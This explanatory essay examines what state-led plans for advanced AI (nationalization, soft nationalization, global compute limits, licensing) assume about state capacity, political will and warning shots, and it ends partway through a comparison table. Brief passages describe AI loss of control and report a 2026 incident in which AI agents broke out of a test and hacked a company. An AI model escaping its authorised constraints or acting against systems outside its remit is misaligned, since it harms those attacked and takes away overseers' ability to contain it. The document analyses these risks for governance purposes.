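# What AI transition plans assume about state capacity, political will and warning shots

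## What do state-led plans for advanced AI ask of governments?

State-led plans for advanced AI would give governments, rather than AI companies, the final say over who may build the most powerful AI systems and when the work has to stop. These systems are known as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train them by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions or trillions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and it is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Many AI companies say they want to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI substantially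 smarter than humans at all such tasks.

Some authors doubt that companies can manage the risks of such systems alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that favours a halt, argue that even worried developers are "stuck in a collective action problem", because a developer that stops alone hands the lead to a rival. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, adds that AI company leaders tend to believe in the technology's upside and expect enormous personal rewards from it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies control their AIs and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem.

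All of this comes from one institute, and AI researchers disagree about the premise that superintelligence could kill everyone. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on a risk of extinction, though, because it applies to any risk that a company would like to reduce but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone.

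Proposals for state action fall into three broad families:

- Nationalization means that a government owns AI development or commands it directly. A milder form, soft nationalization, builds up control through contracts, security rules, export controls and equity stakes without taking over the companies. Either way, officials have to steer a technical enterprise whose know-how sits in private firms.
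- Global compute limits cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model or gather in one place. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would stop new runs of a size that developers have already carried out.
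- Licensing leaves development with the companies and requires them to get official permission before they train or release certain models. A legislature has to pass the law, and a regulator has to understand the models well enough to turn some of them down.

The families of plans overlap. For example, the draft agreement requires approval for training runs in its middle band, which is in effect a licensing scheme.

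### State capacity, political will and salience

All three families assume a government that can carry out its decisions. Political scientists call this state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money, information, legal powers and means of compulsion a government can actually use. Dincecco and Wang, in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, trace the idea to the sociologist Michael Mann and define it as the state's ability to attain its policy goals.

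Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann compares the despotic ruler to a "Red Queen", much like Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts, who can have anyone beheaded if they are at hand but has trouble reaching people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". They can tax wages at source and enforce their will almost anywhere within a day, but their leaders cannot seize property or overturn the law on a whim.

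Mann adds that democratic states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but weak against dominant ones. This matters for AI because a state that can collect tax from every employee may still be unable to make a very large company stop its main line of work.

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Besley and Persson treat state capacity as an investment. In their model, anyone can work off the books and keep a share 1 − τ of what they earn. People do better by hiding their income if the tax rate is above τ, so τ is the highest rate the government can use. This limit is the state's fiscal capacity. Legal capacity similarly limits how well the state can enforce contracts and property rights. The government can pay to raise both limits, but it has to do so one period ahead, before it knows how badly it will need the money.

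War is Besley and Persson's main example of such a need. Britain introduced an income tax in the budget of 1798, under pressure from war with France, and the United States did so in 1861, during its civil war. Besley and Persson call their statistical evidence preliminary and warn against treating the cross-country correlations as causal. For AI, their model suggests that a register of chips, or a staff able to test models, has to exist before the emergency in which a government wants it. The wartime taxes are partial evidence against this, because those governments built the capacity to collect them after war had begun, though they had years of war in which to do it.

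State capacity has no effect unless those in power are willing to use it. Political will is their readiness to accept the burdens of a policy and to keep accepting them. Scher and colleagues claim that the capacity exists. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

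Governments promise a great deal about fighting corruption. In U4's *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), Derick Brinkerhoff found that speeches, new laws and ratified treaties are poor evidence of political will by themselves. Better signs are that officials commit money, apply penalties in practice and sustain their effort over the long term. By that standard, an AI inspectorate with a ten-year budget is much stronger evidence of will than a summit declaration on AI.

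Will and capacity are hard to tell apart from outside. Officials who doubt that they can carry out a reform may decline to promise it, as U4's brief points out, so apparent unwillingness can be inability. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, include capacity in the definition of will. They say political will exists when enough decision makers share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and are committed to supporting a solution they see as potentially effective. Without the test of effectiveness, they argue, observers could mistake a political ploy for will. That worry is fair, but merging the two concepts hides the fact that a lack of will and a lack of capacity need different remedies. Better inspectors would help if a government rejects a compute limit because it cannot find the chips, but a government that rejects the limit because it hopes to win a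 race needs persuading.

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the minds of voters or officials, whatever they want done about it. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers reflect dissatisfaction as well as importance. In the simplest version of his model, a person names the issue with the largest value of b × |S − Q|, where b is the weight they give the issue, S is the policy or outcome they want, and Q is the actual one. An issue can therefore be named more often because conditions have worsened, even if nobody cares about it more than before. In American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators fell.

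An issue can also lose voters' attention because something else has gone wrong. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that takes voters' minds off immigration for a while, even though nothing about immigration has been resolved. Public concern about AI could fade in the same way.

A government can have capacity, will or salience without the other two. Britain has only the capacity for wartime tax rates in peacetime. It could collect them through the system of deducting tax from wages that it introduced in 1944, but ministers do not now seek them and voters hardly think about them. An ancient emperor who wanted to tax every subject's income at source would have had only will, since by Mann's account no state could do this before about 1850, and no public debate pressed for it. Gun control in the United States comes close to having only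 salience. Mass shootings repeatedly bring it back into the news, yet Congress has passed few new limits, and since 1986 it has barred the federal government from keeping a general register of gun owners. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) uses firearm control as its case study and warns against equating public will with majority opinion.

### Warning shots and capability surprises

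State-led plans often assume that some event will supply the missing political will. A warning shot is an AI incident that falls short of irreversible catastrophe and could move governments to act against a greater danger. It might involve loss of control, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes as a model departing from its authorised constraints to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. It might equally involve people misusing a model that works as intended.

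Definitions of "warning shot" vary widely. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of a worse one by raising concern. It uses the broader term "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book. A plan that depends on a global catastrophe requires a much rarer and much more harmful event than a plan that needs only a serious computer break-in.

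A capability surprise is a leap in what AI can do that alarms or excites governments without having caused harm. The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 was a similar surprise. It injured nobody, but within a few years several governments had research projects aimed at a bomb. A warning shot gives officials a reason to fear the technology itself, whereas a capability surprise gives them a reason to want it, or to fear that a rival will have it first. Nationalization plans rely more on capability surprises, while plans for a global halt rely more on warning shots. A single event can have both effects, as some of the incidents of 2026 did. A break-in by AI agents, for example, does damage and also demonstrates a skill that intelligence services would want.

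### Five questions for any plan

Whether a state-led plan could work depends on the answers to five questions about the government that is supposed to carry it out.

1. What wakes the state? Different officials respond to different things, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research problem which warning shots would matter to which decision makers. Disbelief is one obstacle. An AI policy adviser quoted by If Anyone Builds It said in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe companies that openly said they were working on superintelligence.

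2. Do officials understand the event in the way the plan needs? *Will there be warning shots?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies could then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for leave to hurry ahead with a better AI for pandemic defence. A plan to halt superintelligence would have had its disaster and gained nothing from it.

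3. Does the state then restrain AI or race? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who each expect almost nothing from coming second. Raising their estimate of how bad a disaster would be hardly changes what they do, and it can speed them up if they rate their own chances above their rival's. Restraint in this model requires a change in the payoffs, for instance liability imposed from outside. The result rests heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which real governments may or may not share.

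4. Does it act in time? Enactment lag, the time between an issue's becoming salient and the adoption of a binding law or treaty, runs against technical change. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end a tenfold fall takes about two years, and at the fast end about seven months, so a cap that was safe when negotiators drafted it could be ten times too high when it came into force. Barnett also sorts the ways of losing control by how far governments could undo them. Company lobbying and a refusal to accept foreign inspectors count as reversible. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model count as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, governments can repair a good deal of political failure, but not the technical consequences of having been late.

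5. Can it enforce what it decides? Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while a small cluster is enough to run the finished model. Enforcement is therefore far easier before a dangerous model exists than afterwards, when officials would also have to establish that nobody had kept a copy. Even the easier task means finding smuggled chips and persuading armed forces to open their own data centres to a rival's inspectors. More modest aims do not remove the burden: Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same machinery as stopping it, although a government content with legal liability or company reporting could manage with less, and would get less assurance in return.

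## What do nationalization plans assume about the state?

Nationalization plans assume that a government will see very powerful AI coming in time to take charge of it, and will then handle it better than companies would. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he stood to gain if the technical part of his forecast came true.

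### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, though he also thinks such a project is the only sane option. His forecast has five steps.

1. AI keeps improving in leaps as large as those of 2023. Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026 it would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028 it would start to automate software engineering and other office work.
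2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations help to persuade them, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a bioweapon or hack critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated American laboratories could do the same.
3. Around 2026 or 2027 Washington takes fright, and the national security agencies become heavily involved.
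4. The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily". The quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's, and he compares the merger to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He expects something like a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud computing companies and the government. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.
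5. A chain of command under elected officials replaces the judgement of chief executives.

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a sufficiently alarming demonstration of surprising capabilities is enough to make the government act, even if nobody has been hurt. He mentions warning shots as one of the things that will affect the timing. The forecast is less grim than one in which the government waits for a disaster, but it requires more of officials, who have to act on what a system could do before it has done it.

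### Covid and the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner models the government's awakening to AI on its response to Covid in early 2020. As he tells it, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows when the epidemic was growing exponentially. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP.

Governments did act quickly on Covid, but the trigger was different because they were responding to a disaster. By mid-March 2020 the virus was filling hospitals in Italy and killing people in the United States. Much of the American money went out as payments to households and loans to firms, which the tax authorities and banks already knew how to deliver. Running a research laboratory is a different kind of job. The closest match from the pandemic is Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme of May 2020, which worked largely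 through contracts with private drug companies.

His other model is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and officials responded by setting up an advisory committee that achieved little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for $6,000 in research funding. The American committee then ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The capability surprise took more than two years to produce a large project, even though Europe was at war for nearly all of that time. Roosevelt had approved a bigger programme that October, before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack alone does not explain the decision, but the country was already rearming when he made it.

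Situational Awareness concedes most of this, since Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" on AI too. The United States could be late in 1941 without losing the race because Germany never came close to a bomb, but with AI a rival might be close behind.

Other American mobilizations offer a better test. An article in the journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy group, traces the mobilization of 1940 to Axis victories in battle, that of 1957 to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and that of the mid-1980s to Japan's lead in semiconductors. Sputnik was a pure capability surprise. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, but it did not take over the aircraft industry. Alarm about Japanese chips led to Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American firms set up in 1987 with federal money covering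 about half its costs. Sematech is the closest example of a "voluntary" merger in this history, and its members kept competing with each other. In this small sample, capability surprises led to new agencies and funding, and the government took command of industry only in war.

An AI project would also have to absorb companies that already have customers, investors and most of the expertise, whereas no private atomic bomb industry existed in 1941. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes the Manhattan and Apollo projects as efforts that officials planned and scheduled themselves, seldom using off-the-shelf parts, even though private firms did much of the work.

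### Two plans for a government project

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, asked how such a project could succeed. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect an abrupt awakening. But they think Congress would probably fund the whole project only after AI had shown capabilities obviously comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and they argue that it would then be too late to build the project with reasonable security.

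Their evidence on lead times makes this a serious problem. One security expert said that protecting AI models against most operations by the best foreign intelligence services would take at least 18 months to two years. Protection against those services' top-priority operations would almost certainly need new data centres, because existing ones can't be adapted. A former special forces operator thought an attack costing around $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months or more. These are the judgements of anonymous interviewees, and the published version leaves out many technical details, so outsiders can't easily check them. But they fit Besley and Persson's view that governments have to invest in state capacity before they need it.

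In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has taken direct control and asks what would make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and only increasingly senior people could prolong the halt. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the step by a supermajority.

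She adds that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. The plan therefore needs a government that would start a race for AGI and then pause when its own experts could not show that the next step was safe.

### The Defense Production Act

The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse considers its powers very broad, since the government can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The government might effectively ban frontier training runs outside its own project by claiming the necessary computing power for itself, without formally nationalizing any company. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially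 without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Harris and Harris suggest a much narrower use of the Act. The president would invoke Title III, the part on expanding production, to exempt secure AI data centres and their power plants from environmental review. A White House official warned them that even these exemptions can be legally difficult. They also refer to "executive authorities" for dealing with researchers who fail security checks, but they redacted the details, so their view of presidential power may be wider than what they published.

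Other proposals would use the Act to give AI-related orders priority. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would use Title I to prioritise contracts for items such as gas turbines. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme and wanted AI items to receive a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay, argues that the call for an AGI programme reads like an insertion that does not match the rest of the Commission's report. If so, the Commission may have deliberated little before making the best-known official endorsement of an AGI project.

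Using the Act to take all the computing power that a company's rivals need would be new, whereas moving a turbine order to the front of the queue is a familiar use. A plan that relies on taking the computing power therefore assumes that judges would allow it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised him to do so.

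### The case for soft nationalization

Some analysts think the government will gain control over frontier AI, but probably not through a single project. They expect soft nationalization, in which officials add one control after another as their security worries grow. Early controls might be reporting rules, government liaisons inside the laboratories and security clearances for researchers. Later ones could include approval requirements for training runs, seats on company boards or a "golden share", which lets the government veto major decisions. Officials would take full ownership only as a last resort.

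They argue that owners would fight a takeover in court, and that the Constitution entitles owners to compensation for property the government takes. The compensation would be enormous because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and officials could not easily buy only their AI laboratories, which are closely tied to their search, cloud computing and advertising businesses.

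The political argument is that American policymakers have favoured private competition since the 1980s and credit it with the country's lead in AI. A takeover would remove the competitors and could lose the lead it was meant to protect. Officials also may not need ownership. They can impose security rules if they are worried that China will steal a model, and they can sign a contract if they want a military version.

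This account assumes less about the state than Aschenbrenner's does. It does not depend on a sudden consensus, and each lever has a precedent in some other industry. It still assumes that officials will choose levers with national security in mind and that the levers together will give the government real control. It is also hard to prove wrong. Governments routinely use contracts and reporting duties in their dealings with industry, so if these count as soft nationalization, almost any policy other than inaction will confirm the forecast.

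### What happened in 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions of *Situational Awareness* against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on course, but the political ones had mostly failed so far. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so the political forecast could still come true. But Aschenbrenner's central claim was that leaps in capability would cause the political change, and by May 2026 they had not.

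Opinion may have moved further than policy. *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), a report by an Atlantic Council commission, says that policy solutions and partnerships "once thought impossible" have come within reach. It describes the commission's work as the first effort of such scale since the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and as proof that the country needs a new form of public-private partnership. The report uses Mythos to date the effort and does not credit the model with the change, so it is only weak evidence that a capability surprise opened up the debate. The commission also asked for partnership rather than a government takeover.

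The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to coercion. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, which had refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The two measures are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the model is indispensable to national defence and the second that its maker is too risky to buy from. The methods fit soft nationalization, since officials used contract terms and legal threats without changing who owned the company. But the purpose fits none of the plans. Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge partly because he doesn't trust companies to be careful, whereas here the company was defending limits that the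 state wanted to remove.

Washington also used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This is the clearest match for soft nationalization, since export controls give officials a say over who receives a product while its owners keep the company. But Dubach counts a loosening of export controls among the moves that went against Aschenbrenner's advice. Officials have both tightened and loosened these controls, while the theory of soft nationalization implies steady tightening.

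*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump had said in June that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The obvious precedent was the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in August 2025. Trump talked of making people partners in the AI revolution, and Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument a few days earlier. Minority shareholdings are a common lever of soft nationalization, but both men were responding to anger about jobs and concentrated wealth more than to a threat from abroad. A stake like the one in Intel, which came without a seat on the board, would give the government a share of the profits but little say over how a company trains its models.

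Gizmodo reported that in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". In name, this is the closest thing yet to The Project, and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it fits the prediction that national security officials will take charge. It would confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast only if the Force came to command researchers, computing power and a budget of its own. Otherwise it is another way for the government to influence AI companies, much like the voluntary accord that six companies had signed at the White House the week before.

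Soft nationalization has thus done better than The Project so far, with the reservation that it was the easier forecast to get right.

### Would a government in command do better?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would cope with the hardest decisions. He calls its competence perhaps the most important open question and complains that hardly anyone has studied it. Most of the energy, defence and security experts Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. The Department of Energy was their preferred home for the project. Yet its own staff told them in December 2024 that nobody could get more than one gigawatt of power to a single site within a couple of years, while people installing gas turbines thought three to five gigawatts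 was possible.

Harris and Harris therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. Companies would do the technical work, and private investors would fund most of it in exchange for a share of the returns. This takes their plan a long way from the Manhattan Project and towards soft nationalization.

Cost is part of the reason for the retreat. Harris and Harris write that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20 per cent of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the project would cost significantly more than that each year. It would also need funds that don't lapse at the end of the financial year, which Congress dislikes granting because they reduce its control.

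It is harder to judge whether a government would be cautious. A single project would stop American companies from racing each other, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could apply one set of pause thresholds without worrying that the least careful company would win. But the race with China would remain, and she expects it to tempt the project's managers to accept some risk of catastrophe when test results are unclear. Harris and Harris want to sabotage and delay Chinese AI work from the start. They also warn that signs of losing control may be ambiguous and easy to dismiss under pressure. If the project exists to beat a rival, its managers will always have a reason to dismiss those signs.

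Critics also object that the project would concentrate extraordinary power. Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but a weaker one against leaving it to several companies that answer to the same laws and can expose each other's misconduct.

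A footnote in Aschenbrenner's own chapter also counts against the reply. He observes that a private coup would not need the cooperation of a laboratory's employees, since AI would have automated most of their jobs by then. A president or the director of a government project would not need the cooperation of subordinates either. Generals can restrain a ruler only while the ruler needs them, so the old checks might fail in the situation for which Aschenbrenner recommends them.

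Secrecy makes accountability even harder. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and neither did Vice President Truman. Aschenbrenner says the country should not repeat this and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board binding authority and whistleblowers to have legal protection. Harris and Harris accept that security requires limiting knowledge of the project to a few people, and they admit that nobody has designed oversight for a project like this. All of them want the checks in place before the power exists, but a government that reacted late and in a panic would struggle to build them.

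The project could also lose the people it depends on. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China. Strict vetting would exclude some, and others might refuse to move to a remote site under constant surveillance. Harris and Harris reply that many researchers regard the work as a calling and would put up with a lot to stay involved. They also propose expanding a scheme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners and replacing the slow government clearance process with a faster one. The Manhattan Project recruited many foreign-born scientists, including Fermi and Szilard, but it offered them a part in the war against Hitler. AI researchers could take well-paid jobs at companies instead, unless the government had also ruled that out.

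Free-market critics object more broadly that competition produced the American lead, and that officials who replace it with a single plan will make serious mistakes. Aschenbrenner replies that the private sector would get its turn once the dangerous period is over. He expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence then, much as Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing had rivals that the Air Force could have turned to if Boeing's designs had failed, whereas a merged national project would have no domestic rival to take over.

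## What political path do plans for global compute limits assume?

Plans for global compute limits aim to end the AI race with China by agreement, whereas a national AI project would let it continue. An agreement requires at least two governments to become willing to agree at roughly the same time. Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would slow AI development for about a decade. The MIRI draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would start with national bans and then build international institutions to protect them.

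### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments step in. (Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, also has a separate scheme that he calls Plans A to D.)

Washington's turning point in Plan A is the 2028 presidential election, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026). By then AI is so obviously the main issue that the candidates compete with bold programmes, and the winner carries one out in 2029. The two governments declare where their AI chips are and stop training new models for about six months while they set up verification. Training then resumes on condition that companies publish how they build frontier models. Other countries with AI programmes or a place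 in the chip supply chain join over the next year or two. Each government still regulates its own companies, but it can see what the others allow.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo explains why the two sides might agree. He gives Americans three reasons. AI systems might escape control, a chief executive or president might use them to become a dictator, and rivals who feared either outcome might start a war. He thinks any one of these should persuade almost everyone. The exceptions are the few people who might end up in command of superintelligence, including the president, who would have to sign the deal. Kokotajlo admits that these people have some reason to race.

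He thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse as long as they hold both views. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. They might also conclude that America's advantage in computing power will keep them behind. Plan A would give them American research methods, while the United States kept its lead in chips.

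The American lead therefore frightens Beijing into wanting a deal, but encourages Washington to think it can win without one. For this reason, Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely than China to refuse.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. It doesn't pursue the problem further because the scenario assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world. China, by contrast, behaves in the scenario as the authors think it really would.

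Plan A's forecasts are hard to tell from its advice. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. Kokotajlo says the main recommendations are slower progress, open research, letting other companies and countries catch up, and making progress reversible. Nearly everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. On that reading, the election campaign, the companies' resistance and Beijing's calculations are predictions, but an American president's decision to slow down the country's leading industry is a recommendation. Everything after 2029 depends on that decision.

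Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Multiplying the first range by the remaining 52 per cent gives a chance of roughly 2 to 8 per cent that governments adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade. 80,000 Hours later gave a range of 5 to 20 per cent, but for "Plan A (or something like it)", so the higher figures may not mean that anyone had become more hopeful.

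Kokotajlo has clearly changed his mind about the order of events. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks Beijing would take the request more seriously from a government that had already made some sacrifices. The benefits would also start sooner, which matters because his median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. By that forecast, a president who took office in January 2029 would have an even chance of being too late to prevent it.

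As a first step, he tentatively suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He chose it partly because officials could check compliance without much expertise.

Lack of expertise is also his main worry once a deal is in force. He says Plan A's most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system, probably in the early years, when they have had the least time to learn. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, for instance because of a war over Taiwan. The first is a failure of state capacity, and it could happen even if every government remained fully committed.

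### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the text of an agreement to be ready for when world leaders "are mobilized", because they think negotiation and adoption will then have to be quick. They don't say when governments will agree or what will persuade them.

Under the draft, governments would adopt the agreement in stages. Appendix C describes the steps from present conditions to the full agreement, and Appendix B suggests what different actors could do immediately. Membership would also grow gradually. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, other powerful states might join it, and the wider coalition would include as many countries as possible. A small council would make the rules easier to change, since fewer governments would have to consent.

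Staging reduces the political will needed for the first step, because a government can take that step without accepting the last one. But staging takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay increases the likelihood of some developments that could make monitoring impossible, such as the spread of AI hardware and looser bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Leaders would therefore have to begin while the danger still seemed too remote to justify a full halt.

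The draft is frank about the price:

- Countries would give up beneficial AI capabilities, and industry and financial markets would bear losses.
- The United States would give up its technological lead in AI.
- Verification might leak sensitive information.
- The agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, although Scher and colleagues think the present course creates more.

Scher and colleagues expect states to accept this sacrifice once they understand the risk of superintelligence. The United States and China would then use their influence to bring in nearly all other countries, and offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Economic sanctions could pressure countries that refused. They add that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people who don't fear rogue AI might also support it. This could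 make the coalition larger but less reliable. A finance minister who joined because of unemployment might be satisfied with a tax on AI companies, and would then have little reason to insist on a halt.

They also disagree with Kokotajlo about how much the United States could achieve by pausing first. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Kokotajlo replies, in effect, that Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the United States is the best way to slow China. Both could be right, because a Chinese company might close the existing gap quickly and then advance more slowly once it had nobody left to copy. But American leaders would have to give up their lead before finding out whether China would slow down, which would be very hard to defend in an election.

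### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's plan starts at home. It has three phases, each with its own demands on national governments.

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, "Safety", calls for countries to immediately put in place laws, policies and institutions that stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. *A Narrow Path* claims that these measures should prevent superintelligence for 20 years if countries implement them properly. This assumes that legislatures will act before any international body exists to make other countries do the same. It also assumes that almost every country able to build superintelligence will act, since a ban in one country does not stop a developer in another.

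Phase 1, "Stability", creates international institutions to prevent rivalry between states or development by rogue groups from causing the restrictions to collapse. Governments would have to give these institutions enough authority to be effective, even in a dispute with a rival. The countries that legislated first would be vulnerable until the institutions worked, so the plan depends on them keeping their restrictions in place between the two phases.

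Phase 2, "Flourishing", uses the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, ways of measuring it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. By then the original alarm may be many years old. Governments would have to keep enforcing the ban while paying for research that might not produce results for a long time.

The plan also relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" to license developers, enforce the bans and check the safety case for each new system. *Local detours on a narrow path* questions whether China could provide such a regulator, and uses Chinese experience in technology regulation, financial oversight and energy policy to show how enforcement can fail.

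Chinese officials can restrain a large company. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of the financial technology firm Ant Group days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation. But an agency that answered to the Communist Party would probably not stop the Party itself if it decided that it needed a more powerful AI model. American agencies have a milder version of the same weakness, since presidents choose their heads.

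The table sets the three plans against the five questions that any state-led plan has to answer.

| Question | Plan A | MIRI draft agreement | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wakes the state? | AI dominates the 2028 election | Leaders come to understand the risk; no date or event | Policymakers accept the case and legislate at once |
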